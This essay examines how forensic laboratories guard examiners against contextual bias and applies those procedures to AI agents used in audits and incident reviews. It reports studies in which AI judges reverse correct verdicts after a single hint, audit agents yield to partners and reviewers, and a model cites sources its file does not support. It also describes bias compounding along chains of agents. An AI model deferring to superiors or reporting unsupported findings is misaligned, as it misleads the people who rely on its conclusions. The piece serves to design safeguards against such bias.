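# Forensic science procedures against examiner bias, applied to AI agents that audit and investigate

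## Examiner bias and AI investigators: the background

A forensic examiner, such as a fingerprint or firearms analyst, compares or interprets evidence and reports a conclusion. Forensic laboratories use several procedures to prevent bias in these conclusions, mainly contextual bias, in which information irrelevant to the task changes the conclusion. A laboratory may hide that information, delay it, have a second person repeat the work without it, or test the examiner on cases whose answers the laboratory already knows.

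Accounting firms and researchers now give AI models similar work, such as reading accounts, checking other people's output and reconstructing incidents. These models can also be biased toward a client, a superior or an expected answer. It is still unclear whether forensic procedures would reduce that bias or at least expose it. No published study appears to have tested a full forensic protocol on AI investigators. Laboratories' findings about human examiners therefore apply to AI only by analogy, though narrower experiments on AI models test parts of the idea directly.

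### The Mayfield case

On March 11, 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police recovered fingerprints from a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify them. An FBI examiner marked seven features in one of the prints and ran a computer search, which returned 20 candidates. On March 19 he concluded that one of the 20, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19 the Spanish police attributed the print to an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day. The official account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

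The misidentification was partly bad luck, because ten features in the print from the bag roughly fitted both men's fingers, which is extremely unusual. But the DOJ Office of the Inspector General also found that the examiners had reasoned "backward", using Mayfield's clear reference print to decide what the blurred one showed. The evidence for this is good, because the original coding for the computer search survived. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner who did that coding changed the type or position of five of his seven features, each time bringing them closer to Mayfield's. The Inspector General's office established from Daoud's prints that the examiner's first reading had been right for four of those five. He also charted five more features that Daoud's finger does not have.

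The laboratory did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when it made the identification, so his religion did not play the part that his lawsuit alleged. By April 13, when the Spanish police reported that the prints did not match, the examiners knew his religion and that he had represented a convicted terrorist. The unit chief admitted that if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American washing-machine advertisements, the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought this knowledge likely contributed to the failure to reconsider, though less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners.

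It is harder to say how much the second examiner's knowledge of the first answer mattered. A panel of outside experts convened by the FBI called the later checks "tainted". The Inspector General did not find enough evidence for that, partly because an independent, court-appointed expert with no FBI colleagues to please made the same mistake. His mistake seems to give that finding only limited support, because his job was to review the FBI's identification and he therefore knew the answer he was checking. He later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His case is evidence against pressure from colleagues as the explanation, but not against the influence of knowing the answer. The unit chief told the Inspector General's office that knowing his two colleagues' conclusions did bias his own review.

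Three kinds of information could have biased the examination: a reference print that the examiner needed but used too early, biographical facts that he did not need, and a colleague's conclusion. The Inspector General recommended that examiners document what they see in a crime-scene print before comparing it with anything, and that the laboratory adopt procedures for blind verification.

### Why honest examiners go wrong

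None of this required anyone to act in bad faith. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a review of bias across the justice system, gives the usual psychological explanation, which is that expectations, past experience and motives guide what people attend to and how they interpret it, mostly automatically and without awareness. This is normally useful because it makes perception fast, but it causes harm when the expectation comes from a source that shouldn't influence the judgment. Dror adds that bias has more influence when a method leaves more to the examiner's discretion. This fits the Mayfield print, where the invented features were in blurred or ambiguous areas.

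Skill is a poor defence on this account. Experts have stronger expectations than novices and more selective attention, so experience can even make matters worse. Nor does it help much to tell an examiner to be objective. A person who does not notice an influence cannot subtract it, and people are relatively blind to their own biases. Dror goes further and holds that deliberate efforts to suppress a bias can strengthen it. The argument for procedures does not need that stronger claim. It needs only that good intentions are unreliable, and Thompson (2019), in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, a report to the US National Institute of Justice, draws the same lesson from the psychological literature. (Both men are advocates as well as reviewers: Dror helped to develop one of the procedures below, and Thompson's project set out to design protocols.)

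Dror also lists as a fallacy the belief that using technology is enough to protect against bias. That seems right, but his explanation of human bias is about brains and shouldn't be applied wholesale to language models, which may be biased for other reasons. An instruction to be objective might work better or worse on a model than on a person, and only experiments on models can settle which.

### The procedures

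To shield examiners from irrelevant information, a laboratory must first decide what they should not see. Thompson found in interviews that forensic scientists often disagreed about this. Under the definition he helped draft, which the US National Commission on Forensic Science adopted in 2015, information is task-relevant only if it helps the examiner draw a conclusion from the evidence submitted for examination, by correctly applying an accepted method. All other information is task-irrelevant. A suspect's confession may be excellent evidence of guilt and still be irrelevant to a fingerprint comparison. If the examiner relies on it, a court that hears both the confession and the fingerprint result counts the confession twice. Relevance can also change between stages of the work. Mayfield's reference print was relevant to the comparison, but not to the earlier step of reading the print from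 the bag.

The rest of the discussion turns on four procedures:

- Context management means controlling which case information reaches the examiner, usually through a case manager who sees everything and passes on only what the task needs. (Thompson also uses the term more broadly, to cover the next two.)
- Sequential unmasking means releasing information in a fixed order, so that the examiner records a judgment on the evidence before seeing anything likely to sway it.
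- In blind re-examination, a second examiner repeats the key judgments without the biasing information, and without knowing the first conclusion. The check in the Mayfield case was non-blind verification: the second examiner knew what the first had decided.
- A planted case is a test case with a known answer that the laboratory slips into ordinary work, so that the examiner does not know it is a test.

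### What an investigative agent is and what it sees

An investigative agent is an AI model that gathers and weighs evidence, often with tools, and reports findings in an audit, review or investigation. A simpler kind of AI judge gathers no evidence and only grades the text it is given. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of agents that act as judges, argues that the simpler kind fails when a reliable verdict depends on evidence outside the supplied materials. Tools let an agent fetch that evidence, and memory and planning let it carry out checks that take many steps. A partial agent is an investigative agent whose findings favor a party or an expected answer for reasons other than the evidence.

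During a run, the model works from a single growing record of the operator's instructions, the files the agent has opened, the results its tools have returned and the earlier conversation. A manager's remark about what the audit will probably find goes into the same record as the invoices unless the people running the agent keep them apart.

In one respect, agents should be easier than people to shield from biasing information. A laboratory cannot make an examiner forget a confession, but an operator can start a fresh session, a new run of the model that carries over only what the operator deliberately passes to it from earlier runs. The operator can also do a masked run, which removes chosen information, such as a party's name, from the model's input. Neither measure removes what the model learned in training, and an agent with a search tool may find information that a case manager left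 out.

A difference in scope also weakens the analogy. Fingerprint comparison is a narrow task, so deciding what is irrelevant to it is comparatively easy. An auditor or incident investigator has to combine many kinds of evidence, and a lot of context is relevant to that work. Forensic science has a similar problem. Thompson found that bloodstain analysts disagreed about whether to interpret only the stain or also use witness statements and pathology reports to work out what happened at the scene. Many investigative agents have the second, broader kind of job.

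*KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) describes the fullest recent example of such agents at work. The accounting firm set 100 agents to review a real company's financial statements while human accountants worked on the same audit. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the company, which KPMG did not name, belongs to the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London. Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said that the agents went "deeper" than the human team and sometimes asked "better questions", but that the firm could not yet scale the technology to thousands of audits. Human staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from previous audits when needed, checked the work throughout and signed off on the results. These arrangements matter more to the question of bias than the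 agents' reported performance does, because instructions can convey what the person giving them expects, and data from a previous audit can carry over its conclusions.

KPMG is not the only firm doing this. In June 2026 Deloitte announced a framework that connects the new and existing agents in Omnia, its audit platform (O'Bannon, 2026, *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia to Advance Audit*). *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, 2026) describes a similar expansion at PwC.

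The best-documented example of AI incident review is a research exercise, not a deployment. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two AI models to reconstruct from saved logs what other AI agents had done in a simulated bank. In a typical question, an agent has sent money to an account, and the model must say which earlier document contained the account number and which document the agent cited. Some versions of the file held only the log of tool calls, while others added the acting agent's own description of what it did, the user's original request, or both. This is realistic material for an AI incident reviewer, and it includes testimony from the party under review. One model often named the right source when nothing in its file established the link, a hazard that an accuracy score alone would miss.

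### Four sources of partiality

A partial finding can have several origins, and a procedure that deals with one may do nothing about another.

The source of bias closest to the Mayfield error is a hint about the expected answer in the files or the prompt, such as an earlier verdict, a colleague's note or a party's reputation. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied AI judges that check the work with tools, and found that a single plainly worded hint led them to reverse many verdicts that had been correct. It doesn't rule out showing judges an earlier verdict, since some are right and useful, but argues that a judge should credit one only when its own investigation confirms it. Forensic practice would instead withhold the verdict at least until the second examiner has reached a conclusion. Which approach is right probably depends on whether anyone can train or prompt a model to weigh a hint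 properly.

Deference occurs when an agent's finding moves toward the wishes of whoever assigns or reviews the task, even when that person offers no new evidence. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, put language models in the role of an audit associate, without tools, and found that most yielded to the engagement partner, peers and an outside reviewer, but not to the client's finance chief. Auditors' independence rules focus mainly on the client, so a firm that tested its agents only against client pressure might pass an agent that yields to the firm's own partners.

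Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, more favourably than it deserves. It matters in practice whenever a model reviews a report or code that it, or a related model from the same company, wrote. Removing the author's name may not prevent this bias, because a model might still respond to the style of its own work.

The last source of bias is a tendency the model acquired in training, such as favouring one kind of institution or finding fault where there is none. The case file does not cause this bias, so filtering the file cannot remove it, and neither can starting a new session. A second run of the same model will tend to share the bias and make errors on the same cases, which are called correlated errors. Agreement between the two runs is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it appears to be.

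These categories overlap. For example, Wang notes that models learn to agree with users partly because the human preferences used in training favor agreement, so deference is partly a trained bias. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. An operator can delete a hint, keep a superior's opinion out of the prompt, or assign the review to an unrelated model, but only the developer can retrain the model.

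### Limiting partiality and detecting it

A procedure limits partiality if it makes findings less biased, and detects partiality if it shows someone that a finding or an agent was biased. It can do one without the other. Hiding a confession from an examiner may limit bias very well, but then nobody learns whether the confession would have swayed her. A planted case can reveal bias without correcting it. Sequential unmasking arguably does both, because the examiner records an early judgment before seeing the biasing information, and any later change can be compared with that record.

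The Mayfield case shows that a record can reveal an examiner's bias without limiting it. The examiner's coding for the computer search accidentally recorded his first judgment, which later allowed investigators to see where he had shifted. It didn't limit his bias at the time because he routinely ignored his earlier coding when he began a comparison. The Spanish police's negative result gave the FBI laboratory a second, stronger chance to detect the error, but two days later the laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident" in its identification.

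Limiting bias and detecting it also call for different measurements. For limiting bias, the relevant measures are how much less often irrelevant information changes a finding, and whether accuracy falls because the procedure also hid useful information. For detecting bias, they are the share of biased findings the procedure catches and the number of sound findings it flags by mistake. Experiments often report results for only one of the two goals, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

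## How the procedures are meant to work, and their AI counterparts

### The case manager

Forensic scientists have disagreed for more than a century about how much an examiner should know about a case. In an 1894 treatise on disputed handwriting, William Hagan advised document examiners to rely only on the writing itself and, if possible, not to know what result their client wanted. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) contrasts this advice with the concern that examiners can know too little. Two forensic scientists, Keith Inman and Norah Rudin, described laboratories that misunderstood the facts of a case and ran tests that were useless or even harmful to the investigation.

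Thompson proposes dividing the work between a case manager and an analyst, who must be different people for the scheme to work. The case manager talks to the detectives, helps decide which specimens to collect and how to test them, and instructs the laboratory. The laboratory therefore still has someone who knows enough to ask a sensible question. The analyst does the tests and comparisons, and learns only the facts that bear on them, such as the surface a fingerprint came from or the weather a bloodstain was exposed to. The case manager then takes the analyst's report to the investigators and explains what it means for the case.

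The case manager needs a rule for what to pass on. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, puts the official definition of task-relevance into mathematical form. Let *E* be what the examiner observes, *H* the proposition that two items have the same source, and *A* the proposition that they have different sources. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, *p(E|H)* / *p(E|A)*, which is how many times more probable the observations are if *H* is true than if *A* is true. A further fact is task-relevant if knowing it changes either probability, and task-irrelevant otherwise. For example, the fact that a surface was curved is task-relevant because curvature distorts a fingerprint, which affects how many discrepancies to expect between two prints of the same finger. A confession is task-irrelevant because, if the suspect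 left the print, the prints should look alike whether or not he confessed.

The same test works for an audit. Suppose an anonymous employee alleges that a purchasing manager takes kickbacks from a supplier. The bare allegation is a good reason to read the invoices, but it is irrelevant to interpreting them, because it doesn't change how they would look if he were guilty or innocent. If the employee adds that the supplier splits large bills to stay under an approval limit, that detail is relevant, because it describes how the invoices would look if the allegation were true. A case manager could pass on the detail about split bills and leave out the purchasing manager's name. The separation isn't complete, since a request to look for split bills already hints at suspicion.

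### Sequential unmasking

Some biasing information is also necessary. No one can compare a crime-scene print with a suspect's print without looking at the suspect's print. Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, dealt with this problem for DNA, in a letter that came out of a two-day meeting in Washington in December 2007. (Thompson, Inman and Rudin were among the eleven signatories.) Crime-scene samples are often degraded or contain DNA from several people, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read the ambiguous parts to fit it. The letter proposes this order of work:

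1. The analyst reads the crime-scene sample alone. She lists the alleles (the genetic variants that the test detected), estimates how many people contributed DNA, and judges how likely it is that the test missed something. She writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
2. The laboratory reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there anyway, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst works out what the unknown person's profile could be and records that too.
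3. The laboratory calculates how common such profiles are in the relevant populations.
4. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and check it against what she has written.

Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories already do the early steps without a suspect whenever they search a database for an unknown offender. They also warn that case managers may accidentally leak information, and suggest an "information firewall" to prevent it. In a 2011 article, Thompson adds that the method may be feasible only when the examiner can list in advance the characteristics that a match would have. DNA analysts can do this, and auditors often can too, since a genuine purchase should leave an order, a delivery note and a payment.

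In a reply to the letter, the biologist Jeffrey Wells objected that nobody knew how often such bias occurred, and that if laboratories adopted the procedure, nobody would know whether it had helped. Krane and colleagues agreed that more research was needed but saw no reason to wait, because sequential unmasking costs almost nothing. Wells's second objection still partly holds. The written record shows where an analyst changed her reading after seeing the suspect's profile, but nobody can see the biased readings that the procedure prevented.

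### Limits on changing one's mind

The 2008 version lets the analyst freely revise her first reading after the unmasking if she documents the changes. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015) considered this too loose in *Context Management Toolbox*, because documentation makes a biased change visible but doesn't prevent it. A total ban on changes would be too strict, since the examiner sometimes notices an oversight after seeing the reference sample. They called their compromise linear sequential unmasking because the reasoning should run in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

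A laboratory could restrict changes to an examiner's first reading in several ways. It could cap the number of changes, which would probably have caught the Mayfield examiner, who altered five of his seven features. It could allow examiners to add features but not delete them. In the most developed option, the examiner rates how sure she is of each part of her first reading, for example with green, yellow and red labels. If she later changes something she marked as questionable, she can easily justify it. If she changes something she marked as certain, the laboratory might send the work to another examiner for blind review or refuse the change.

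The ratings are also useful before the unmasking, because a suspect's profile could easily sway a first reading with many low-confidence features. Dror and colleagues suggest that in such cases several examiners read the trace independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the reference.

### The expanded version

Linear sequential unmasking is designed for comparisons, where the items to put in order are a trace and a reference. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended it to decisions that draw on many kinds of information, and called the result Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E). CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary from a US center for forensic statistics, presents LSU-E as a framework for managing all the information available to an analyst. Experts should take the information in order, starting with whatever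 is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body before anything else. Dror gives the example of a detective who watches the camera footage before reading the eyewitness statements.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned the framework into a worksheet. The analyst lists each item of information, notes when she considered it, and rates it on the three criteria. But she has to read an item to rate its biasing power, and by then she has already been exposed to it, which is an argument for having someone else do the sorting.

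The criteria can also conflict. If a supplier's bank account belongs to the purchasing manager's wife, that fact is objective and highly relevant, but it will bias how the auditor reads everything afterwards. Dror's rough rule is that an examiner should have information that is very relevant and only slightly biasing, but that it may be right to withhold information that is only mildly relevant and extremely biasing. The bank account falls between these extremes, so it is probably sensible to reveal it late.

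### Ordering information is different from hiding it

The developers of these methods have objected to calling them all "blinding". *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* says that blinding, or masking, means the examiner does not have the information. Under sequential unmasking, she eventually gets it. Dror writes that the method is less about keeping information from examiners than about giving it to them in the best order. Osborne (2017), in a *Commentary on* an article by Lockhart and Satya-Murti, similarly objects that the article equated linear sequential unmasking with blinding, when the method blinds examiners to the reference sample for a time but also prescribes the order of the whole comparison.

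The distinction matters in practice because sequential unmasking protects the examiner's first reading of the evidence, but she makes her final decision after the unmasking. In Thompson's example from DNA work, the suspect has an allele that is missing from the crime-scene sample. The analyst must judge how likely it is that the test failed to detect the allele, and if she knows about the case, her view of the suspect's guilt can influence that judgment.

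### Blind re-examination

Fingerprint examiners commonly follow a sequence called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), in which a second examiner does the verification. Spellman, Eldridge and Bieber (2022), in *Challenges to reasoning in forensic science decisions*, note that laboratories verify in very different ways. The value of verification depends on whether the second examiner knows the details of the case, sees the first examiner's notes, or knows who the first examiner was and what he decided. In a blind re-examination, the second examiner gets only the items and the task-relevant facts and records her own conclusion, and someone else compares the two conclusions.

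Dror explains that non-blind verification is weak because whatever caused an error the first time can cause it again. In April 2024 an Oregon court accepted this reasoning. It barred the prosecution from telling the jury that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions before starting.

Blind review takes more work because the second examiner has to start from scratch. This is one reason to reserve it for certain cases, such as when an examiner changes a high-confidence judgment. Repeating the work is much easier with AI agents, so an operator could plausibly have them re-examine every important finding.

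### How a correct answer can mislead

Thompson argues that telling an examiner about a confession may make the examiner right more often while the legal system does worse, because the court will count the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner's conclusion. He calls this the criminalist's paradox. His argument is a response to the common objection that examiners should be given context because it helps them reach the right answer.

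An invented fraud case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the odds that a supplier's account is fraudulent are 1 to 20 before anyone looks. A tip arrives, and such a tip is 5 times more likely if there is fraud than if there isn't. The payment records are 4 times more likely if there is fraud. If the tip and the records are independent apart from their connection to the truth, the decision-maker can multiply:

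1/20 × 5 × 4 = 1

These are even odds, or a 50% chance of fraud. Now suppose the agent reading the records has seen the tip and absorbed it, and therefore reports that the records are 20 times more likely under fraud. The decision-maker doesn't know this, so she adds the tip herself:

1/20 × 5 × 20 = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1, or 83%, although no one has found any new evidence.

The agent's figure of 20 would be correct as a summary of the tip and the records together. If the decision-maker knew that it covered both, she could leave the tip out and arrive at even odds. In principle, good labeling would solve the problem as well as withholding the tip would. But the examiner would have to know how much of the figure came from the tip. People are poor at detecting such influences on themselves, and it would be unwise to assume that models are better.

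The damage is worse if the tip turns out to be malicious. If the records were read independently, the decision-maker can discard the tip and is left with odds of 4 to 20, or about 17%. If the tip contaminated the reading, she still has odds of 20 to 20, or 50%, after discarding the tip. Spellman and colleagues describe the same problem in court. If a DNA result influences a fingerprint examiner and a judge later excludes the DNA, the examiner's testimony still reflects that result, and nobody can cross-examine its influence.

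Thompson describes the case of Josiah Sutton, a young Texan whom a jury wrongly convicted of rape. The victim had identified him, and a DNA analyst had reported that he was a possible source of the DNA. The analyst knew about the identification before she did her test. The victim knew about the DNA result when she testified, which seems to have strengthened a shaky identification. Later DNA testing ruled Sutton out. The jury had treated the identification and the DNA result as independent evidence, although each partly depended on the other.

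Even a small influence can make a reported match much weaker evidence. Thompson modeled fingerprint decisions as a threshold on perceived similarity, using data from a large accuracy study. At the threshold that fitted the data, a reported match had a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation halved the ratio to about 250, and each further quarter roughly halved it again. The ratio falls because a lower threshold makes true matches only a little more common, while false matches, which start out very rare, multiply quickly.

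These procedures still allow someone to consider all the evidence. Forensic scientists sometimes tell Thompson that they would not want a doctor to diagnose patients blind. He replies that the doctor should consider everything because the doctor makes the final decision, whereas the forensic scientist is more like the technician who interprets a scan for the doctor. An AI agent could be in either position. KPMG's audit agents reported to people who signed off on the work, so they resembled the technician. If an agent decides alone whether to freeze a payment, it should take the tip into account at some point, because nobody after it will count the tip a second time.

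### An AI version of the protocol

The closest published design for AI is a technical disclosure by Avneet Singh Chhabra. Chhabra, in *Techniques for Preventing Anchoring Bias in AI Investigative Analysis*, holds that instructing a model to ignore biasing information is less effective than physically keeping it out of the model's input while the model forms its hypothesis. The system works as follows:

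- Redaction. Software divides the source data into redacted evidence and "attribution" data (presumably whatever points to a responsible party), and checks the division in several passes.
- Blind hypothesis. The model sees only the evidence and writes a hypothesis in a set format.
- Gate. The system will not go on until this hypothesis exists, has passed validation and is in storage.
- Verification. The model receives the evidence and the attribution data together.
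- Discrepancy log. The system records the differences between the blind hypothesis and the verified findings, and leaves the original hypothesis unaltered.

The protocol ends with a record that the operator followed it. The record can include a cryptographic hash, a short code that would expose later tampering. The abstract contains no test data, so the claim that separation works better than instruction is a design assumption that still has to be tested in experiments on models.

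As a translation of the forensic procedures, the design is fairly faithful. Redaction does the job of the case manager, and the two stages are sequential unmasking. The gate improves on what laboratories can do with people. The Mayfield examiner was free to ignore his earlier coding, while an agent cannot get the second batch of files until the first judgment is on record. But the abstract mentions no confidence ratings, no limit on how far the final findings may depart from the blind hypothesis, and no second examiner. ("Verification" here means a second look with more information, which is different from a fingerprint laboratory's verification.)

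An operator could have the agent state its confidence in each point of the blind hypothesis, and could send any reversal of a high-confidence point to a blind re-examination in a fresh session, preferably with an unrelated model. This only helps if the stated confidence is informative. If a model marks everything as certain, every change triggers a review, and the ratings don't separate suspicious changes from ordinary ones.

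In the kickback case, a person or a separate model session might act as case manager and read everything, including the allegation. The case manager asks the agent whether the records support the payments to "Supplier 7", not whether the purchasing manager took bribes. Original documents are better than a summary, which may stress whatever the case manager already suspects. Names have to come out of file names and email headers as well as the text. The agent then lists the payments that lack an order or a delivery note, gives the innocent explanations it can think of, and states its confidence. The operator saves this where the agent cannot edit it. The agent next gets the contract and price list, then the purchasing manager's explanation, and last, if ever, the allegation and any earlier auditor's conclusion.

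The agent's tools are the weak point because they let it choose which folders to open and what to search for, whereas a DNA analyst works on the sample she is given. The company's email may contain the allegation, so the firewall has to cover the tools as well as the prompt. The agent's expectations can also shape what it collects before it records any judgment. Dror recommends that the person who collects fingerprints at the scene not compare them in the laboratory. Similarly, one agent could gather the files under a written search plan, and another could interpret them in a fresh session.

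An operator can also run the same model on the same records with and without the allegation and compare the findings, which no laboratory can do with a single examiner. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the operator would need several runs of each kind to tell the effect of the allegation from chance.

### Comparing features and reconstructing causes

Spellman and colleagues divide forensic work into two kinds. In feature comparison, which includes fingerprints, firearms and handwriting, the examiner judges whether two things are similar enough to have come from the same source. A case manager can usually keep outside information from the examiner. In causal and process judgments, such as fire investigation, bloodstain analysis and pathology, the analyst tries to establish how something happened. The analyst often needs context, and the main difficulty is keeping several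 explanations open as evidence comes in.

A survey they cite illustrates the difference. Of 16 common kinds of case information, there were 11 that at least 80% of the 40 pattern-evidence analysts agreed were irrelevant to their task. Among the 12 crime-scene analysts, no item reached 70% agreement. The second group is very small, but its result is what we would expect if people who reconstruct events cannot say in advance what information they will need.

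Audits involve both kinds of work. Matching an invoice to an order and a delivery note is close to feature comparison, and the supplier's reputation has no bearing on whether the quantities agree. Deciding whether a company has set aside enough for bad debts, or whether odd payments are fraud or carelessness, requires knowledge of the business and the people in it. Incident investigations are mostly causal. An agent explaining why a system failed needs to know how the system normally behaves and what changed the day before. If an operator filtered the agent's case file as strictly as a fingerprint examiner's, the agent would probably do a worse job.

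This limits what can transfer from forensic science, but some of it still can, because a causal inquiry can often be split. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), on investigations of suspected medical misconduct, describes a lead investigator who knows the case and keeps the toxicologists blind to it. Dror suggests a similar split for autopsies, where one pathologist cannot avoid seeing the body but another can judge from the scans alone whether the injuries fit a fall. Spellman and colleagues describe the protocol of a New Zealand agency that goes further and has someone check the whole bloodstain interpretation. The checker gets diagrams of the stained items and, on request, limited facts such as where an item was found, but no medical findings, witness statements, police theory or notes from the first examiner.

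An AI investigation could work this way, with blind sessions for narrow questions, such as whether two signatures match or whether a log entry came before a crash. A lead agent that knows the context would still have to combine the answers. The more useful measures for that agent control the order in which it receives information and keep it considering alternative explanations. Dror recommends that investigators form a hypothesis from the evidence before hearing anyone else's, and then consider several. Intelligence analysts have a formal method for this, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which they list hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, then rate how well each pair fits. Spellman and colleagues warn that the method has had very little testing and can give too much weight to doubtful evidence against a hypothesis.

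They also criticize a habit of fire investigators that an AI incident reviewer could easily share. The investigator lists possible causes, rules them out one by one, and accepts the one that remains, even when no direct evidence supports it. This reasoning is valid only if the list was complete. It also makes it easy for the investigator to reach a conclusion they already wanted.

### Partiality that needs no cue

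Dror and colleagues list five levels at which biasing information can reach an examiner: the trace evidence, the reference material, the case information, expectations from past experience, and the organization's culture. Sequential unmasking deals with the reference material, and case managers deal with the case information. The examiner brings past expectations and the organization's culture to every case, so filtering the file cannot remove their influence.

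An AI agent's training is the counterpart of a human examiner's past experience. If training has left a model inclined to find fault, masking might make this worse, because an agent with less information relies more on its expectations. Sequential unmasking would not expose the problem, because the agent would lean the same way before and after the unmasking, and the discrepancy log would be empty. An empty log is therefore weak evidence of impartiality, and finding this kind of bias requires testing the agent on cases whose answers someone already knows.

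Some trained tendencies depend on a cue. A model that favors large firms, for example, has to recognize that a firm is large. Deleting the name will help reduce this bias, unless the model can work out the firm's size from the invoices.

### How bias passes along a chain

Investigations usually involve several examiners, which can reduce the risk that one person's error goes uncaught. Dror uses the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which each layer of checking has holes but an error gets through only if the holes line up. This works when the layers are independent, and he describes two ways they lose that independence. In a bias cascade, the same biasing fact reaches one examiner after another, as when everyone in the laboratory hears about the suspect's criminal record. In a bias snowball, each examiner who has been swayed becomes a further source of bias. For example, a DNA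 analyst learns that a witness identified the suspect, and then the fingerprint examiner learns about both the witness and the DNA result.

Suppose a second agent in the fraud example examines delivery data that should multiply the odds by 2. Given the tip, the records and the delivery data, the correct odds are 1/20 × 5 × 4 × 2, or 2 to 1. If each agent separately absorbs the tip, a cascade occurs: they report factors of 20 and 10, and a decision-maker who counts the tip again gets odds of 50 to 1. If the second agent instead reads the first agent's report and adopts its figure of 20, it reports 40, and the odds become 200 to 1. Guilt now looks almost certain, when the evidence leaves a one-in-three chance of innocence. Real agents might absorb only part of what they read, which would make the distortion smaller, but it would still grow with every agent added to the chain.

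Teams of AI agents are especially vulnerable to this because one agent's written output is often the next one's input. If the agent that opens the case writes "likely kickback scheme" at the top of its notes, every later agent may read that line before it reads any invoices. Influence can also loop back to an earlier stage. Dror describes prosecutors who press a laboratory to reconsider or reword its report, and a supervising agent that keeps returning a draft until it approves of the conclusion would have much the same effect.

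Dror's remedy is compartmentalization, in which each examiner gets only the information the task needs and the findings are combined at the end. He also wants all communication between the parties recorded, partly because people are less likely to pass on improper information if others can see that they did. Recording is easy with AI agents, since an operator can log every message between them. Compartmentalization is harder, because developers often have agents share notes to avoid repeating each other's work, while a blind re-examination requires a second agent to repeat the work without seeing the first agent's notes.

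## Experiments on human examiners

Psychologists test for contextual bias by giving examiners the same evidence with different stories. If the story is irrelevant and the conclusions still differ, the story probably caused the difference. To test a remedy, they also have to compare examiners who use it with examiners who don't, and give both groups the same biasing story. Researchers have run dozens of experiments looking for bias but far fewer testing remedies. All the experiments below were on people, so they bear on AI agents only by analogy.

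### Fingerprints and DNA

In the best-known experiment, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron took fingerprints that five experienced examiners had declared a match years earlier. They showed each examiner the old prints again, but presented them as the prints from a notorious misidentification. The Psychologist reported that only one of the five still called the prints a match, three said they did not match, and one could not decide.

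Dror and Charlton then tested six examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. *The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) describes the design. Each examiner judged eight pairs of prints from a real case they had already decided. Some pairs came with no extra information. For others, the examiner was told that the suspect had confessed, which suggests a match, or that he was in custody at the time of the crime, which suggests no match.

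This study is usually quoted as finding that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, apply that figure to both kinds of story, while Kassin and colleagues apply it only to the custody story and to matches that had originally been correct. On either reading, the figure represents at most eight changed judgments, because six examiners judged eight pairs each, for a total of 48.

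Examiners also change their minds without any biasing information. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* measured this under conditions designed to minimize bias, and Kassin and colleagues put the rate of changed decisions at about 10%. At that rate, about five of the 48 repeated judgments in the six-examiner study would change anyway, so context might account for only three more changes. That study is therefore weak evidence on its own. The five-examiner study is stronger evidence. With a 10% background rate, four or more changes out of five would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries, assuming that these prints were no harder than average. But the researchers used an extremely strong biasing story that practically told the examiners the answer.

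The examiners that Kassin and colleagues describe abandoned correct matches because of context, whereas the FBI's examiners in the Mayfield case made a false match.

*Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) combined the two fingerprint studies and found that examiners repeated their earlier conclusions 89% of the time. Kassin and colleagues give the effect size of the biasing information as 0.45 in one study and 0.41 in the other, which is moderate by the usual conventions. Dror and Rosenthal's paper seems to be the only meta-analysis of bias in forensic examiners. It covers at most eleven examiners, and Dror was an author of both studies.

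The DNA study is a comparison rather than a controlled experiment. In a gang rape case, one of the attackers accepted a plea bargain and named others. The prosecution could use his testimony only if other evidence supported it. The laboratory's analysts knew this and concluded that a complicated mixture of DNA implicated the men he had named. Dror and Greg Hampikian later gave the DNA results to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed with the original analysts about a suspect who had always denied involvement. Four called the sample inconclusive, and 12 excluded him.

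Nobody assigned analysts at random to know or not know about the plea bargain, so the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways, such as their laboratory's rules for reading mixtures. The 17 also disagreed among themselves without any biasing information, so the sample was open to interpretation.

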